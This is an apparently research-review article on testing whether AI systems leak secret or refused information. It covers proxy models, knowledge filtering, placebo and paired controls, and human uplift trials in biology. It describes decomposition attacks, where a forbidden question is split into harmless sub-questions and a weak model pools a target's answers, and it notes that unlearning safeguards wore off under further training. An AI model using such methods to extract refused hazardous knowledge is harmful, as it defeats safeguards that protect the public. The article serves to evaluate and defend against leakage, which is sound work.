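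Circuit breaking wore off quickly when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the filtered models still lacked the missing knowledge. Training the proxy to combine answers could therefore bring back knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. Filtering also withstood deliberate attempts to add the knowledge, through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

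A model that knows nothing about the subject may still score above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. They therefore also used the 868 questions that remained after they removed any that three other models could answer from the options alone. A filtered proxy needs similar precautions, or its prior will partly reflect test-taking skill.

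The main drawback is that these models are weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped the original model's training once it reached 50% on the biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. Their open-book test also put the whole answer in one passage, so it doesn't show that a filtered model can combine hints from several replies. No published leakage test appears to have used a filtered model as the proxy.

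Filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from training data rather than whole documents. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. A model trained on the full data could match the filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, it needed about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

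However, removing a whole subject also removes background knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave replies to medical questions that were about four times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's. A person trying to work out a medical secret would usually have basic medical knowledge, such as what a kidney is. A proxy without that knowledge may fail to recognise a useful clue, so its low score would be weak evidence of what that person could infer. An ideal filter would remove the forbidden answer and any text that states it outright but keep the background knowledge. This is difficult when thousands of documents imply the same fact.

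A filtered model is most useful when compared with an unfiltered model of the same design. O'Brien and colleagues have released such models. If both read the same pool and the filtered one gains far more, masking is a likely explanation. If neither gains, the tester still has to check whether the models are bad at using what they read.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, hoping the wrong facts would suppress the right ones. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. Even if it had worked, it would have created another problem for a leakage test, because a proxy that starts out confidently wrong can show a gain larger than the information in the target's answers.

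### Using a smaller or older model

Choosing a small model is much easier than removing knowledge from a large one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Better training methods can fit more reasoning skill into the same number of parameters, but each stored fact still takes up space. Under ideal training, a model stores roughly 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, although some estimates are as high as 3.6. At 2 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model could hold about 0.75 gigabytes of facts, and a 70-billion-parameter model could hold over twenty times as much.

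*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) describes a model with only 3 billion parameters that approaches the strongest reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers but lags well behind large models on tests of broad knowledge. This is close to what a leakage test needs, which is a model that reasons well but doesn't know the answer. But noticing that a remark about London time rules out Cairo takes background knowledge as well as reasoning, unlike solving a well-defined mathematics problem. A small model may lack both the forbidden fact and the ordinary facts needed to infer it.

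The limit on storage also applies to the total number of facts, so a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular one is missing. A small model may well know a famous fact, and it may have stored the answer even if it gets the question wrong. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers per question and found that reasoning improved recall of stored knowledge more in less capable models than in stronger ones. They take this as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge relative to what they can recall directly. Small proxies, like large ones, therefore need a chance to reason before the tester records the prior.

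Brown and colleagues partly avoided the trade-off by having a more capable model write the questions and a small model combine the answers. This improves the questions without giving the small model more knowledge. It doesn't help if the small model can't combine the answers, and the tester has to make sure the questions don't contain the more capable model's own knowledge.

An older model is useful mainly when the answer concerns events after its training data ended, because it can't have learned about them from that data. It may still have learned about a lighthouse built in 1874. For established facts like that, choosing an older model of the same size mostly means using one that is worse at interpreting text.

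### Secrets the proxy can't have learned

The most reliable method is for the tester to invent the secret and draw it at random, so that even the most capable proxy cannot know it in advance. The tester can then use the best reader available as the proxy. Fairoze and colleagues used random digits as the secret, and a test such as InferPriv can similarly use invented facts about a user.

Inventing a name is not enough to keep a model from knowing or guessing the answer. Lee and colleagues created 1,158 names for their fictional items and discarded 697 because at least one model claimed to recognise them. The names also carried hints. When models were not told whom to imitate, they rated the invented twins of well-regarded items 0.79 points higher than those of badly regarded ones. If a tester invents a town called Nordhavn and asks which country it is in, a proxy will probably favour Denmark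 or Norway. The tester should therefore draw the country at random, independently of the name.

Random digits make a very clean secret, but they leave out much of what a leakage test is supposed to measure, because there are no related facts to ask about or reason through. A tester can restore some of this by inventing a small world. Suppose a fictional museum's chatbot must not reveal when its lighthouse was built. It may say that the lighthouse went up in the year of the great flood, that the flood came nine years after the bridge opened, and that the bridge opened in 1865. None of these replies gives the date, but together they imply 1874.

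The tester can change the years on every run, add more steps, or leave out one of the facts to see whether the proxy still gives a confident answer. The tester can also easily measure the proxy's reading ability by giving it all three facts directly. If the proxy can't work out 1874 from those, a low gain from seeing the chatbot's replies is no evidence that the chatbot didn't leak the secret.

The target gets the lighthouse date, like any planted secret, from its instructions rather than from its training. Training the target on documents about the invented museum would be more realistic, but the tester would then have to check that it had learned the date. Even then, the target might still behave differently on a subject that its developers had trained it to treat as dangerous.

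Real facts newer than the proxy's training data are a compromise. They fit naturally with other facts about the world and can take several steps to infer, but the proxy hasn't seen them. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models really don't know such facts. GPT-5.1's squared error rose by about 0.13 for events after its training data ended, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 after its own, later cutoff. On events that none of the nine models could have seen, their average error was 0.24, almost the same as answering 50% every time.

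But a new fact can still be predictable. For example, Li and colleagues asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash put the probability at 67%, citing a rate of about one new signatory a month. No country signed, but the example shows why a tester still has to measure the prior.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a developer's stated cut-off is only a rough guide, and that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past it. The release date is a much safer limit, as long as nobody later adds new information to the model's system prompt. With an open model, the tester can keep a copy whose weights never change.

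This requirement makes the newest models harder to use as proxies. The most capable models tend to have the most recent training data, which leaves the fewest new facts to ask about, and comparing several proxies requires facts newer than all of them. The target also has to know the facts, so it must either be newer than the proxy or have documents the proxy can't see. A frozen open model avoids some of this trouble because the supply of facts it can't know grows every month. But its reading ability doesn't improve, so it will gradually become a worse stand-in for an adversary with access to current models.

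## How can we tell that the gain came from the target's answers?

When the proxy makes its second attempt, after reading the target's answers, it has more text in its context, has usually spent longer on the problem, and has seen the question restated in smaller parts. Any of these could raise its score even if the target revealed nothing. To rule one out, the tester adds a control run that keeps that feature but removes the target's information.

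| Other explanation for the gain | Control |
|---|---|
| The proxy had longer to think | Let the proxy answer its own sub-questions |
| The sub-questions or options contain clues | The same control, with the options shown at both readings |
| Any text of that length would have helped | Give the proxy irrelevant or swapped answers |
| The proxy guessed luckily | Allow as many guesses on text written without the secret |
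| The grader was lenient | Hide the condition from the grader and check a sample by hand |
| The proxy stopped refusing | Count refusals at both readings |

### The same message without the secret

The most direct control is to have the same assistant write a message for the same task without access to the secret. Huang and colleagues built InferPriv around this comparison to test whether routine messages reveal private facts. They invented ten users, each with 27 ordinary memory entries, such as a degree or a receipt for hiking socks. They also chose ten sensitive attributes (six health conditions, two religions and two kinds of financial difficulty) and ten tasks, such as confirming a hotel booking or arranging a group dinner. Combining users, attributes and tasks, and leaving out implausible combinations such as a pregnant man, gives 950 cases.

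In each case, the assistant writes five replies with three extra records in its memory that point to one attribute, and five without them. A second model, the guesser, then tries to name the attribute. The score is

leakage = average over cases of (hit with the records − hit without them)

where a hit is 1 if any of the five replies leads to a right guess and 0 if none does. The subtraction removes lucky guesses and background hints. Huang and colleagues also excluded two of the 100 combinations of attribute and task, because in those the assistant had to act on a sensitive record to do its job.

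In one case, a coordinator asks a user with type 1 diabetes about hotel needs for a conference. The assistant requests a refrigerator for insulin, and the guesser's first guess is diabetes. When the assistant writes five replies without the diabetes records, the guesser names only the user's vegetarian diet each time.

The table shows the results when the assistants were told not to overshare. The last two columns are in percentage points above the control.

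| Assistant | Reply named the attribute | Inferred, one guess | Inferred, three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4 | 37.4 |

Three of the assistants almost never named the attribute, yet the guesser could infer it in 16% to 25% of cases beyond the control rate. The control makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the clues may not have been subtle. "Insulin" is not on the study's word list for diabetes, so the hotel request above counts as an inference. Huang and colleagues also list keeping kosher and asking for a halal meal as typical clues, though many people would call these disclosure.

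The control doesn't correct for counting the best of five replies. Suppose a single reply leads to a right guess 10% of the time with the records and 2% without. If the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of five leads to a right guess is 41% with the records and 10% without. The score is then 31 points, even though a single reply gives the reader an advantage of only 8 points.

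A stricter control would use replies written with a different sensitive attribute in memory. Given any unusual food request, a guesser might list diabetes, high blood pressure and a bowel condition, and one of its three guesses would often be right. That would be scored as identifying the user's condition, even though the reply revealed only that the user has some health problem. Checking how often the guesser names diabetes when the user has gout would distinguish identifying the condition from detecting that there is one, and this could be done with the existing replies.

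GPT-5.6-Luna did all the guessing, so these estimates measure leakage to that model only. It comes from the same company as GPT-6.1-Sol and may be better at picking up patterns in that model's answers, which would exaggerate the gap between GPT-6.1-Sol and the Sonnet and Gemini models.

The paper is also inconsistent about what the guesser sees. The formal definition includes both the incoming message and the reply, but the description of the experiment and the guesser's printed instructions include only the reply. The instructions are probably more accurate. A real recipient knows what the sender asked and can tell which details the assistant volunteered, so the published rates may be too low for such a recipient. Omitting the incoming message is unlikely to have created a false gain, since it was also omitted in the control.

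### Letting the proxy answer its own questions

Researchers cannot easily rerun a target without something it learned in training, so Brown and colleagues replaced the target with their 7-billion-parameter proxy. The proxy split each forbidden question into 3 to 12 sub-questions, answered them itself, and then attempted the forbidden question. Its accuracy ranged from 27.6% to 33.2% and did not rise steadily with the number of sub-questions.

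This control keeps the extra thinking, the restated question, and any clues in the sub-questions, which the proxy writes while seeing the answer options. With these alone, the proxy scored little above the 25% expected from guessing, so GPT-5's answers seem to account for the further gain of about 15 points when the proxy received them. Jones and colleagues' baseline, in which one weak model did both steps alone, serves the same purpose.

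One weakness of this control is that a small model's own answers are often wrong and could mislead it. The control score would then be too low, and we would attribute too much of the gain to the target's answers. A further run that gives the proxy the sub-questions without any answers would help show whether this happened.

Brown and colleagues' second control used WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 is willing to answer. They compared asking GPT-4.1 directly with having another model, Mixtral-8x22B, combine GPT-4.1's answers to sub-questions. Splitting the questions lowered accuracy. They conclude that the extra computation from splitting does not generally help, so the gains on refused questions must come from the target's answers.

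In Brown and colleagues' comparison, though, accuracy could have fallen just because Mixtral is worse at combining answers than GPT-4.1 is at answering the whole question, even if splitting the question helped Mixtral a great deal. A comparison with Mixtral working alone would be more informative, which is why the first control is the stronger evidence.

### Irrelevant answers as a placebo

Even with the self-answering control, a strong target's answers are longer and more fluent than a small proxy's. This difference might improve the proxy's performance regardless of what the answers say. To test this, the tester can give the proxy a placebo, which is text that resembles the target's answers but is unrelated to the secret. In the holiday example, the placebo could be replies that the assistant wrote for someone going to Oslo. If these also raise the probability that the proxy assigns to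 Lisbon, the information in the replies written for Ana can't explain the whole gain.

A related experiment suggests that this check is worth running. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) measured how much reference text improved a model's answers, which a model judge scored from 0 to 5. The right text raised the average score by 0.81 compared with no text, while irrelevant text raised it by 0.63 and fluent noise by 0.60. The right text's advantage over irrelevant text was only 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.45, so the experiment didn't establish that the content mattered. If a leakage test showed the same pattern, an evaluator who hadn't included a placebo would count the full 0.81 as leakage.

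The placebo in that experiment was imperfect because some of the irrelevant text contained answers. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) studied models that read several proposed solutions to a problem before giving their own answer. Its placebo was a set of solutions to unrelated problems, and it avoided the earlier flaw by removing any placebo answer that happened to be correct. The placebo made the models less accurate, and 104 of their 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. A placebo can therefore push the proxy below its normal level, which makes the gain over the placebo too large.

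The type of irrelevant text also matters. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) tested two older models, Llama 2 and MPT, on questions where the prompt included a document with the answer. Adding random documents improved accuracy in one prompt layout. Adding documents on a similar subject that lacked the answer reduced accuracy, and even a single such document reduced it sharply. A tester should therefore try at least two placebos, one on an unrelated subject and one on the same subject, and report the gain over each as well as over no text.

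A placebo from the same subject can understate the target's total contribution. If the tester swaps the pools of two chemistry questions, the proxy may still learn some general chemistry from each one. That benefit came from the target, but subtracting the placebo score removes it. The swapped pool is still a good control for testing whether the target leaked the answer to a particular question.

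Average accuracy can also hide the effect of irrelevant text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant text changes individual answers even when the average barely moves, and that longer text generally has a larger effect. These changes would inflate both IIL and the share of wrong answers corrected, because both measures give little or no weight to right answers that the proxy changes to wrong ones.

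No published test that pools a target's answers to several questions appears to have used swapped or irrelevant answers as a control. Studies of planted secrets have used related controls. Fairoze and colleagues retrained each of their decoders with the secret labels shuffled, so that there was nothing real to learn. These decoders had an advantage of at most 0.02, which rules out the training procedure as the source of the signal. Fairoze and colleagues also put several numbers of the same length in the model's instructions and told it to protect only one. The decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance, but did no better than chance on the others.

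Holtzman and West included a placebo in every trial, the story written with another secret. When they showed each pair of stories in only one order, DeepSeek picked the first story 76% of the time and Sonnet 72%. They therefore tested every pair in both orders, so that a reader that always picks the first story scores exactly 50%. Similarly, a multiple-choice leakage test can rotate its options, because reading a pool may change which letter the proxy favours.

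### Would a web search have done as well?

Even if the gain came from the target's answers, an adversary may have been able to get the same information elsewhere. Suppose a museum's chatbot says that the museum's lighthouse opened nine years after the town bridge, and a local history website says the same. The chatbot has still leaked a clue to the lighthouse's age, but preventing it from giving that answer would protect very little.

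The tester can compare the target with a web-search baseline, in which the proxy gets a search engine instead of the target, with the same questions and the same number of queries. A better version lets the proxy search the web in both conditions and query the target in only one, since a real adversary would use both search and the target. The difference between the two conditions then shows what the target adds to public information.

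Brown and colleagues mention web search as one of two simple strategies that solve most existing safety tasks, but they report no run with search. No published leakage test of this kind appears to include one, perhaps partly because search is hard to control. Search results change from week to week, and for a public test such as WMDP the proxy could find the questions with their answers, so the tester would have to block those pages. A search baseline is unnecessary for randomly planted secrets because no website contains them.

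### When grading errors create a gain

A grader that makes mistakes at a constant rate shrinks the gain but doesn't create one. Suppose it accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *a*, the measured accuracy is

*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 95% and *f* at 10%, a true gain of 20 points appears as 17.

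*f* may change between the two readings. After reading the pool, the proxy may write longer answers full of correct-sounding detail, and a grader may accept more wrong answers as a result. If true accuracy stays at 30% while *f* rises from 10% to 25%, measured accuracy still rises from 35.5% to 46%.

Hiding which condition an answer came from is an obvious precaution, but it won't solve this problem, because the detail is still visible in the answer. The tester can have people check a sample from each condition, estimate *s* and *f* separately, and solve for the true accuracy:

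*a* = (measured accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this gives 30% both times. It also helps to add a second grader from another model family, which reproduced the main result in *The Copy Ceiling*. However, both graders can still favor more detailed answers.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) compared final answers instead of scoring them. It gave two targets the same questions, used the same models to split the task and combine the answers, and had four blinded model judges choose the more useful final answer. This is a fair way to rank targets if the judges can recognise a correct answer. But it didn't measure how well the adversary could answer before seeing the target's pooled answers, so it can't show how much either target leaked.

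Multiple-choice tests are trivial to grade, but the answer key can be wrong. Brown and colleagues set their key by agreement among strong models, including GPT-4.1, which was also the target in one of their experiments. If GPT-4.1 makes a mistake that the other models share, a proxy that copies the mistake from GPT-4.1's answers is marked correct. The self-answering control can't detect this error, so people who know the subject have to check the key.

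### How large does a gain have to be?

Even with good controls, a small gain may be due to the choice of questions. If a proxy answers half of *N* questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *N*)

For 50 questions, this standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. If the tester compares two such scores as though they came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, and a gain must be at least about 20 points to be convincing.

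The before and after readings use the same questions, though, so a paired comparison can look at the change on each one. Suppose a proxy goes from 20 right answers out of 50 to 27, a gain of 14 points. If it corrected 8 answers and spoiled 1, the paired standard error is 5.7 points, and the gain is about two and a half times that. If it corrected 15 and spoiled 8, the standard error is 9.4 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a study reports only the two accuracies.

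Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how much pairing can help on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. The smallest detectable difference between two typical models is about 11 points in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Without averaging, a paired leakage test would need nearly 800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, assuming a standard error of 7.1 points at 50 questions.

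Many studies calculate error bars from repeated runs over the same questions. These error bars measure only what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation between such runs. They leave out what Wang calls data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. A proxy that gives identical answers every time would have error bars of zero, even if it would score 10 points lower on another 50 questions.

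Brown and colleagues ran their 50 questions five times and report 45.3% accuracy for GPT-5, with a margin of 2.5 points. If that margin is the standard error across runs, it leaves out the error from the choice of questions, which we can estimate from the same figures. A single right-or-wrong answer at 45.3% accuracy has a variance of 0.248. A run-to-run standard error of 2.5 points over 250 answers accounts for 0.156 of this, which leaves 0.092 for differences between questions. Over 50 questions, those differences add a standard error of 4.3 points, so the combined standard error is about 5 points, twice the reported margin.

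Treating the 250 answers as independent would not fix this, because five answers to one question provide less information than answers to five different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered data. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that the correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

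InferPriv has a similar problem. It has more than 900 scored cases but only ten attributes, ten tasks and ten users, and Huang and colleagues report no error bars. Leakage depends heavily on the combination of attribute and task. Without the privacy instruction, the leakage rates of GPT-6.1-Sol and Sonnet 5.5 had a correlation of 0.71 across the 98 combinations. A different choice of attributes could therefore raise or lower all the assistants' scores together. Small differences between assistants are also doubtful, since Sonnet leaks slightly more than Gemini with one guess and slightly less with three.

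Repeated runs can also miss some prediction noise. In a leakage test, the proxy's questions, the target's replies and the proxy's final answer can all vary. If the tester collects one pool of replies and repeats only the final answer five times, the error bars don't reflect how much more or less information another set of questions might have drawn out. To include that variation, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure, at least on a sample of the forbidden questions.

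A quick check is to measure the prior twice and score the second reading as though it came after a pool of the target's answers. The average difference between the readings should be close to zero. If two readings of the same prior often differ by 4 points, a 5-point gain after reading the target's answers is weak evidence of leakage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from the same model.

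## Does a model's gain predict what a person would learn?

There is very little direct evidence on whether a model's gain predicts what a person would learn. Brown and colleagues suggest only that a helpful-only model may be a cheap but imperfect replacement for a person without expertise. For instance, a weak model could represent someone with modest programming skills who does the easier steps alone and gets help with the rest from a stronger model. The appeal is mainly practical, since a proxy can attempt the same fifty questions repeatedly against many targets, and nobody has to recruit volunteers or show them hazardous material.

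Brown and colleagues' main argument concerns an attacker who already runs an unrestricted open model and uses it to combine a stronger model's answers. The proxy is then the attacker's own tool, and its score measures what that tool can do, so the argument doesn't depend on substituting a model for a person. The substitution matters when a tester wants to claim that the target's answers would help a novice who reads them.

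### Which way do the differences push the estimate?

| Difference | Proxy's gain compared with a novice's |
|---|---|
| The proxy already knows some of the answers | Too low, because of masking |
| The proxy knows related facts that the novice doesn't | Too high, because it understands more of the clues |
| The novice can search the web | Too low if search explains the clues, too high if search alone finds the answer |
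| The novice can go back and ask again | Too low |
| The novice may notice that an answer is wrong | Too low, if the novice knows enough to notice |
| The novice gets tired or skips parts of the pool | Too high |
| The test asks for an answer, not an action | Too high, as a measure of what the novice could do |

Suppose the travel assistant recommends trying the custard tarts. A proxy that associates them with Lisbon will gain a lot, but a novice who doesn't will gain nothing. Masking causes the opposite problem, and telling the model to act ignorant doesn't reliably fix either one.

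A novice who can search the web will soon connect the tarts with Lisbon. But if the novice could find the answer by search alone, the target's replies add little.

Correct answers also don't guarantee practical ability. After reading the target's answers, a person might be able to list every step in tying a difficult knot and still fail to tie it. All these effects vary in size with the subject and the person, so measuring the net bias requires a study in which people and models read the same text.

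### People and models reading the same text

The best evidence comes from inferring personal attributes. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, income and four other attributes. Nine models then inferred the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three did 95.2% of the time.

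These figures measure agreement with people, because the human labels served as the right answers. If GPT-4 contradicted a mistaken label, its answer counted as wrong. Facts that no person had inferred don't appear in the results, so the study couldn't show a model inferring more than a person would.

The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, matched only 51% of the labels. A tester who used it as a proxy would have missed about half of what people found. The people could see the names of the forums and the models couldn't, but this explains only a little of the gap, since just 51 of the roughly 1,200 labels depended on those names.

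People and models mostly found the same cases hard, but GPT-4 did better on cases rated 4 out of 5 for difficulty than on those rated 3. Staab and colleagues explain that the harder cases often depended on a single fact, such as a local drink, which people had to look up and the model could recall. This is an example of the difference in background knowledge between people and models.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, invented the social media users in their study, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Twenty computer science graduate students and four models inferred 12 attributes from posts with text and images, apparently for the same users. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

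| Attribute | People | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 100 | 80–100 |
| Occupation | 55 | 75–92 |
| Education | 35 | 2–19 |
| Relationship status | 30 | 11–23 |
| Age | 22 | 47–61 |
| Hobbies | 17 | 49–57 |
| Income | 0 | 0–2 |

The paper reports average scores of 47 to 54 for the models and 37 for the students. But the models' scores on the 12 attributes average 39 to 49, so only the best model, Gemini, was far ahead. The students could use search engines and language models, so their scores don't measure what people can do unaided. The models also seem to have received extra text about each user's interests, which may explain their lead on hobbies.

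Li and colleagues report a positive correlation between what people and models could infer, without giving its size. Across all 12 attributes, the correlation between the people's scores and the models' average scores works out to about 0.73. But most of that correlation comes from sex, which nearly everyone got right, and income, which nearly everyone got wrong. Without those two, it falls to about 0.33, which with only ten attributes is too weak to distinguish from chance. A tester who relied on these models would have underestimated how much the posts revealed to people about education and overestimated how much they revealed about age.

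People may also fail to notice that a text reveals anything. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) showed 240 people short texts from which a language model could infer one personal attribute, and asked how likely it was that each of eight attributes could be inferred. The participants did only a little better than chance. This suggests that a proxy's gain overstates what a casual reader would pick up. It is weaker evidence about an adversary, who knows which question to answer and is looking for clues. The participants also judged only whether an attribute could be inferred, not what it was.

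None of these three studies measured how well the readers would have guessed without the text, so their results can't be used to compare gains. The closest comparison comes from research on scalable oversight, or how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Brown and colleagues point out that researchers in this field make a similar assumption about weak models and non-experts.

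In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two expert models argue for different answers to a reading comprehension question. A judge who lacked the information needed to answer it then chose between the two answers. Model judges' accuracy was 48% without a debate and 76% with one. Human judges' accuracy rose from 60% to 88%, the same gain of 28 points.

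This is encouraging for using models in place of people, but the expert models were openly arguing for an answer, whereas a target in a leakage test is meant to withhold it. Equal averages also don't show that people and models learned the answers to the same questions.

### Trials with novices

Several trials have measured how much language models help novices with biology. Participants could question the models freely, so the trials measured a broader kind of help than a fixed pool of harmless answers would give. The models were from around 2025 and are well behind current ones.

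Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. Ten alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 each worked in one. After statistical adjustment, access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The 4.16 in the headline claim that novices became 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio.

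The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored as high as 49%, while novices using them averaged 25%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, though a few participants had found some of the questions online.

The models in this comparison were the helpers, so they correspond to the target rather than the proxy. Still, the result suggests that people can fail to get everything useful out of a helpful model. A proxy that reads the whole pool carefully might gain more than a person would. The result also weakens the assumption that an attacker with an open model will do as well as that model could alone.

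On one task set, all participants received the key scientific paper, and those with models did no better than those without (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues think the paper removed most of the need for help. A person's gain therefore depends on what else they can read, as well as on what the model reveals.

Practical work produced much smaller effects. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet plus language models. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without.

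The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. If so, being able to ask again helps a person less than it first appears.

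In a third trial, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical misuse scenarios in four fields. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. In biology, they rated the instruction as expert-level in 19% of the model-assisted cases, yet the trial found no material improvement over internet access. The standard for a material improvement was strict, because the difference had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10% of the grading scale in two separate comparisons. Even so, good answers from a model don't guarantee that the person reading them will gain much.

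*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the one task they checked, but most of their participants had so little experience that the trial could hardly test it. If the review is right, no single proxy can represent all non-experts.

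None of these three trials appears to have compared the participants' gain with a proxy model's gain from the same material, so they don't test whether a model can substitute for a person.

### An experiment that would test the substitution

A direct test would give people and proxies the same pooled answers and the same questions, and score both the same way. Harmless subjects are enough to start with. Some secrets could be random dates in an invented museum, and others real facts about a subject such as sailing, where people's knowledge varies widely. The stories that Holtzman and West collected would make an easy pilot, since the secrets are ordinary words and readers of differing ability have already tried to guess them.

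The people should include complete beginners, people who have taken a course in the subject, and professionals. The proxies should be helpful-only models of several sizes. For each question, half the readers would get the real pool and half a placebo, such as the pool for another question on the same subject. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves.

Some people should also answer both before and after reading, as a proxy usually does. This method can give a different result from comparing separate groups. Gupta and colleagues compared separate groups with and without a model, and also had one group use a model to improve its own earlier plans. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. People remember their first attempt and may stick to it, whereas a tester can start the proxy afresh each time.

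Accuracy should be the main score, because people's stated confidence can be as misleading as a model's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when participants said they were 100% sure, they averaged about 45% accuracy with models and 35% without them.

Besides comparing average gains, the tester needs to check whether the proxy gains on the same questions as people do, and whether it ranks several targets in the same order. If people and a proxy each gain on 30 of 100 questions, about nine of those will be the same by chance alone.

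This takes a lot of people. With 20 readers of the real pool and 20 of the placebo, the gain on a single question has a standard error of up to 16 points. If the true gains vary between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, even a proxy that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.85 with the measured gains. With five readers of each pool, the correlation would fall to 0.62. The tester should therefore compare how well the proxy predicts the measured gains with how well the gains from one half of the people predict those from the other half.

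If 40 readers in each group answer each of 100 questions, each group gives 4,000 answers. At 20 questions per person, that takes 200 people per group, or 600 for three groups, only slightly more than Gupta and colleagues recruited.

A second stage could let people and proxies question the target themselves, with and without web search, to measure how much the questioning and the search add. A practical task, such as tying the knot, would show how much of the gain remains when people have to act on what they read.

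The tester could then use half the questions to work out how a proxy's gain translates into a person's, and check the result on the other half. A proxy might match people who have taken a course but not complete beginners. Its gain would then be a reasonable estimate for the first group, and the tester would need a different proxy for beginners.
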